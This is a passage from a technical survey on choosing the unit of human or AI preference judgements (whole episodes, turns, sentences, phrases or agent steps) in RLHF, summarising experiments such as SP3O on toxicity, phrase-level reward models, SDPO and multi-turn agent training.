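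People can judge Enduro well from short clips. In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained on comparisons of 1.7-second clips outperformed one that learned from the true score with a similar algorithm. They explain that people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, even if it hadn't yet earned a point. This gave the agent something to learn from before it could overtake anyone. People seem to have judged where a clip was leading more than they added up its points.

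The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole contrast to length. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 comparisons, against at most 66 in the other experiment, gathered them throughout training, and gave the contractors instructions on what counts as good driving. But together the experiments show that a game that is hard to judge over a whole episode can be easy to judge a moment at a time. T-REX's failure with cropped snippets in Enduro doesn't contradict this, because those snippets took their labels from the full episodes they were cropped from.

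### Teaching people how to judge

Researchers can also try to change how people judge, instead of finding a formula that fits their judgments. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) do this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, includes the methods described here. The researchers want to change how people use their goals to compare snippets without changing the goals.

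In one experiment, one group saw each snippet's partial return and another saw its regret, with no instruction to use the number. A control group saw only the snippets. Each group had about 40 people. Seeing either number made people's answers fit the corresponding model significantly better, and the rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often. This isn't a practical method, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward, but it shows that people's judgements are easy to shift.

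The next experiment tested a method that could be used in practice. The researchers taught people to calculate partial return or regret, let them practise with feedback, and then had them judge 50 pairs with no numbers on the screen. Each group had only ten people, but all groups judged the same pairs, which makes the comparison more sensitive. Training again moved the answers significantly towards the intended model.

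Better agreement with the model didn't always produce a better reward. Training people to use regret improved the learned reward, but the answers from people trained to use partial return led to comparatively poor results. Based on Knox and colleagues' proofs, one possible reason is that training made people more consistent and so removed some of the errors that show how large the rewards are. Partial return depends on those errors more than regret does. Nobody has shown that this explains the result.

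The training also needs to carry over to new tasks, because a designer who already knew a task's reward wouldn't need anyone's preferences. The researchers trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge a spaceship game with different visuals and rewards. People trained to use partial return kept using it. The preferences of those trained to use regret fit the regret model no better than the control group's did. People in the regret group also reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second game was too tiring.

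Changing only the question people answer is cheaper than training them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that this also moved answers towards the intended preference model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

Most preference experiments influence their judges without measuring the effect. Christiano and colleagues, for example, told people to judge only what happens in the clip, which pushes them towards partial return. For a robot arm reaching for a target, they told people that staying at a middling distance throughout is better than being close for half the clip and far away for the other half, although adding up the distances would make the two equal. For the four-legged Ant, they told contractors to put standing upright first, and the contractors' labels worked significantly better than those from a program using the true reward. The instructions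 provided useful information about the task that the true reward alone didn't convey as well.

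## Whole responses or parts of them in language models

Developers of language models also have to choose whether to compare whole attempts or parts of them. When a model answers a prompt, the response is the episode and a sentence is a snippet. In a conversation, the whole exchange is the episode and a single turn is a snippet. The smallest step is a token, which is a word or part of a word.

Standard methods usually work with complete responses, as *Drowning in Routine* (2026) notes. A judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and a reward model learns to give each answer a single score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It puts the following score into the Bradley–Terry formula:

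score of a response = β × [ln π(response) − ln π_ref(response)]

Here π is the probability that the current model gives the response, π_ref is the same probability under a copy frozen before training, and β is a constant. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so this score is a sum over steps, like a return. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of response A by 5 and lowered that of B by 5, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred.

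According to *MUSIC* (2025), the two conversations in each pair in conversation datasets often differ only in the final turn, so the label gives little information about the quality of the earlier turns.

Text has two advantages over robot behaviour. A reward model can read everything written so far, so it doesn't need a separate memory. A program can also go back to any point in a response and sample a different continuation, which makes it easy to compare snippets with the same starting point. For an agent that uses websites or other software, the second advantage holds only if the program can reset the environment.

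### The unit judged and the unit rewarded

The unit that a judge compares can differ from the unit that receives a reward. In T-REX, the judge ranks whole episodes, but the network assigns rewards to single states. In standard language-model training, both units are the whole response, so it is easy to overlook that they are separate choices.

The judged unit determines how much the judge has to read and what they can see, while the rewarded unit determines how precisely training can credit or blame a particular passage. A developer can change the rewarded unit without collecting new labels. For example, *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) starts with agent trajectories labeled only as successes or failures and turns them into comparisons between different actions taken from the same state.

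### Toxicity and correctness

A reader can usually recognise an insult without seeing the rest of the response. Context sometimes matters, as when an article quotes an insult to condemn it, but most toxic responses are toxic because of individual sentences.

Whether an argument is valid depends on how its sentences fit together. One invalid argument is "Every multiple of 4 is even. 12 is even. So 12 is a multiple of 4." All three sentences are true, but the same reasoning would make 6 a multiple of 4. A judge who compared the sentences one at a time would miss the error.

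A sentence that is right in context can also look wrong alone. The usual proof that √2 isn't a fraction assumes that it equals p/q in lowest terms, then derives that p and q are both even. This contradiction completes the proof, but a judge who saw only the line "p and q are both even" couldn't tell whether it was a mistake.

Showing the judge the earlier text solves much of this problem, because they can check whether each line follows. They still can't tell whether a valid step helps reach the answer. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) add that models which reward individual reasoning steps typically need human labels for each step. They argue that people have no clear criterion for judging a single passage in a summary or dialogue, but can compare complete texts more easily. They don't test this claim, but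 it is a reason to have people judge whole responses even when the rewards are assigned to parts of them.

### Sentences against whole continuations

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O, their algorithm for learning from snippets, on toxicity. They trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens for each of eight prompts.

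Two other algorithms, Online DPO and P3O, compared the two continuations of each prompt, which gave them eight pairs. For SP3O, the program split all 16 continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, so the judge processed about the same number of tokens in both cases. The judge was an automatic toxicity scorer called Detoxify. The program marked the text with the lower score as preferred and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike the judge in the robot experiments, Detoxify didn't take into account what came after a snippet.

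The researchers plotted toxicity on difficult held-out prompts against how far the model had drifted from its original behaviour, using five training runs per algorithm. SP3O had lower toxicity than Online DPO for the same amount of drift, but P3O did about as well as SP3O. P3O is the fairer comparison because SP3O extends it, so using sentences had no clear benefit at 64 tokens.

They then allowed continuations of 128 and 256 tokens. As the continuations got longer, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while Online DPO and P3O reached it later. Length made little difference to how much toxicity the algorithms could remove for a given amount of drift.

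The number of comparisons is a likely reason. The table assumes that every continuation reaches the limit and that sentences average 16 tokens.

| Token limit | Tokens read per training step | Pairs of continuations | Pairs of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 8 | 32 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 8 | 64 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 8 | 128 |

All the algorithms have a similar budget at each length, but the budget quadruples when the length goes from 64 to 256 tokens. Some of SP3O's speed-up may come from the extra text. The extra text can't explain why the other two slowed down, since their judge also read four times as much. Each of their labels covered four times as many tokens, which makes credit assignment harder.

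All the tests used 64-token continuations, whatever the training length, so they don't show how well the models wrote longer texts. Toxicity is also unusually well suited to being judged one sentence at a time, and the experiment provides no evidence about tasks such as writing proofs.

### People judging turns and conversations

*InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of conversations that mix text and images. Crowd workers rated each turn on four qualities and each complete conversation on five. Models trained on the turn-level preferences captured human judgements better than models trained on the conversation-level ones. Preferences learned at either level helped predict those at the other, though transfer from conversations to turns worked better than the reverse.

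The workers answered different questions at the two levels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. They rated turns on qualities such as the clarity of the images and the text, and conversations on qualities such as completeness and consistency of style.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether other AI models could replace the human judges. The AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on turns and markedly less often on conversations. On a separate benchmark of pairwise comparisons, five models scored 50–54% on turns and 51–55% on conversations. Both ranges are close to chance, so this benchmark provides no evidence that the models found turns easier to judge. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

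### Labels on whole responses, rewards for phrases

Yin and colleagues trained on ordinary preferences between whole responses, but their reward model scores each phrase. A new phrase starts wherever the next token is hard for a language model to predict, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. They put the average of the phrase scores into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the summed reward.

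They then trained Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, using PPO. The first column below shows what the reward model learned to score, and the second shows what received the reward during PPO. The last two columns give win rates on two sets of questions, judged by other language models. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Reward model scores | PPO rewards | Average length (characters) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
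|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no PPO | – | 1,473 | 18.89% | 25.1% |
| Whole responses | Whole responses | 2,164 | 27.05% | 31.3% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 2,626 | 25.56% | 32.8% |
| Phrases | Phrases | 2,257 | 31.05% | 34.0% |
| Tokens | Tokens | 1,940 | 27.82% | 27.2% |
| Whole responses | Phrases | 691 | 14.39% | 11.1% |
| Phrases | Whole responses | 2,079 | 27.15% | 30.9% |

The last two rows are the most informative. When the phrase-level reward model gave each response only one overall score, the results were about the same as with a standard reward model. The gain therefore seems to come from delivering the reward in parts, not from judging each response better. Using a whole-response reward model to score phrases made the policy worse than the original model, which shows that a reward model that works well on complete texts can fail badly on fragments.

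Phrases also beat whole responses on two other starting models. On one with 8 billion parameters, the Arena-Hard score rose from 18.7% to 30.4%. The 2.7-point gap in the table is less convincing because, with Arena-Hard's 500 questions, a win rate near 30% has a sampling error of about 2 points.

Rewarding parts of a response also brings back the problem of the undetermined constant. Averaging the phrase scores cancels the constant when the reward model compares responses, but PPO maximises their sum, so a positive constant would teach the policy to write needlessly long responses. Yin and colleagues avoid this by adjusting each score for the typical mean and spread at its position in the response. Without any adjustment, the AlpacaEval score fell from 31.05% to 19.64% and the responses got longer. Using one mean and spread for all positions did no better, at 17.34%, so the constant can't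 be the only problem.

Such details mattered more than the choice of unit. Changing the adjustment, or how a phrase's reward is divided among its tokens, lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 5 to 14 points, while switching from phrases to whole responses lowered it by 4.

### Turns, segments and sessions in social dialogue

*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared three units in conversations where two characters pursue private goals, such as getting a good price. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated each complete conversation on how far the character achieved its goal (0 to 10) and how the conversation affected the relationship (−5 to 5).

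To make training pairs, the program did the following:

1. Take a conversation in which the agent scored below 7 on its goal, and have GPT-4o find a turn where the agent went wrong.
2. Go back to just before that turn and sample five new versions of the rest of the conversation.
3. Keep the best new version if it scores higher than the original.
4. Have GPT-4o choose the segment of the better version that made the difference, and pair it with a segment of the same length from the original.

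This produced 1,019 pairs. The segments inherit their labels from whole conversations, as T-REX's snippets do, but the two segments in a pair start from the same point and GPT-4o chooses what to keep. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and, on average, considered GPT-4o's choice of the faulty turn correct in 27, ambiguous in 11 and wrong in 2.

The table shows the results of training an 8-billion-parameter model on different amounts of each pair. Every segment starts at the first turn where the two versions differ.

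| Turns used for training | Goal, talking to itself | Relationship, talking to itself | Goal, talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 7.81 | 3.05 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 7.95 | 3.28 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 8.40 | 3.64 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 8.34 | 3.60 | 8.09 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 3.69 | 8.13 |
| All the remaining turns | 8.19 | 3.34 | 7.97 |
| 3 from the worse version, 5 from the better | 8.07 | 3.16 | 7.91 |

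Three turns worked better than one or the whole remainder. But the remainders usually differ in length, and in the theory behind SDPO, every turn's reward contains the same unknown constant, which cancels only if both versions have the same number of turns. Using three turns from one version and five from the other did worse than using three or five from both. When the worse version contributed more turns than the better one, the model could no longer hold a conversation. The whole remainder may therefore have scored lower than three turns (8.19 against 8.34) because of unequal lengths, not because it included too much text.

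The advantage of letting GPT-4o choose the length is also uncertain. It chose three turns in 89% of cases, so only about 110 pairs differ from the fixed three-turn version. Each score comes from a single test run. GPT-4o also helped build the training data and graded the results, which could favour the kind of conversations it tends to rate highly.

### Agents that act over many turns

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared whole-trajectory and step-level preferences for agents that do simulated housework, shop online and query databases. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.5 points over three training runs with whole-trajectory comparisons and 63.8 with step-level ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged about 55.4 with either.

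The near-tie is less surprising given that both methods compare behaviour all the way to the outcome. The "step-level" pairs start at one decision but include everything that happens afterwards, so neither method tests a snippet that stops partway.

The researchers' own method adds such snippets. GPT-4o divides an expert's trajectory into subtasks, such as finding an object, and the program pairs each one with an equally long sequence of the agent's actions from the same starting point. To estimate a sequence's value, the program attempts the rest of the task five times from where the sequence ends and averages the results. This estimate is rough, with a standard error of 22 percentage points if the true chance of success is 50%.

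Training on all three kinds of comparison raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 67.3. Removing the subtask comparisons hurt more than removing either other kind. Part of the gain came from the order of training, which started with short sequences and clear differences. In a separate test, the score fell from 67.8 to 65.3 without this order. These results favour combining the three kinds of comparison, but Gao and colleagues don't report how well subtask comparisons work alone.

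Reinforcement learning with numerical rewards also raises the question of whether to reward whole trajectories or individual steps. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) describes a common approach that gives every turn the same credit, based on the trajectory's outcome, which hides which decisions helped. Individual steps can then get worse even as the overall result improves. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), training on whole-trajectory reward raised that reward by 0.331 on the DeepCoder-MT task, while the average reward for individual steps fell by 0.097. The experiment used no preferences, so it doesn't show whether comparing whole trajectories has the same effect.
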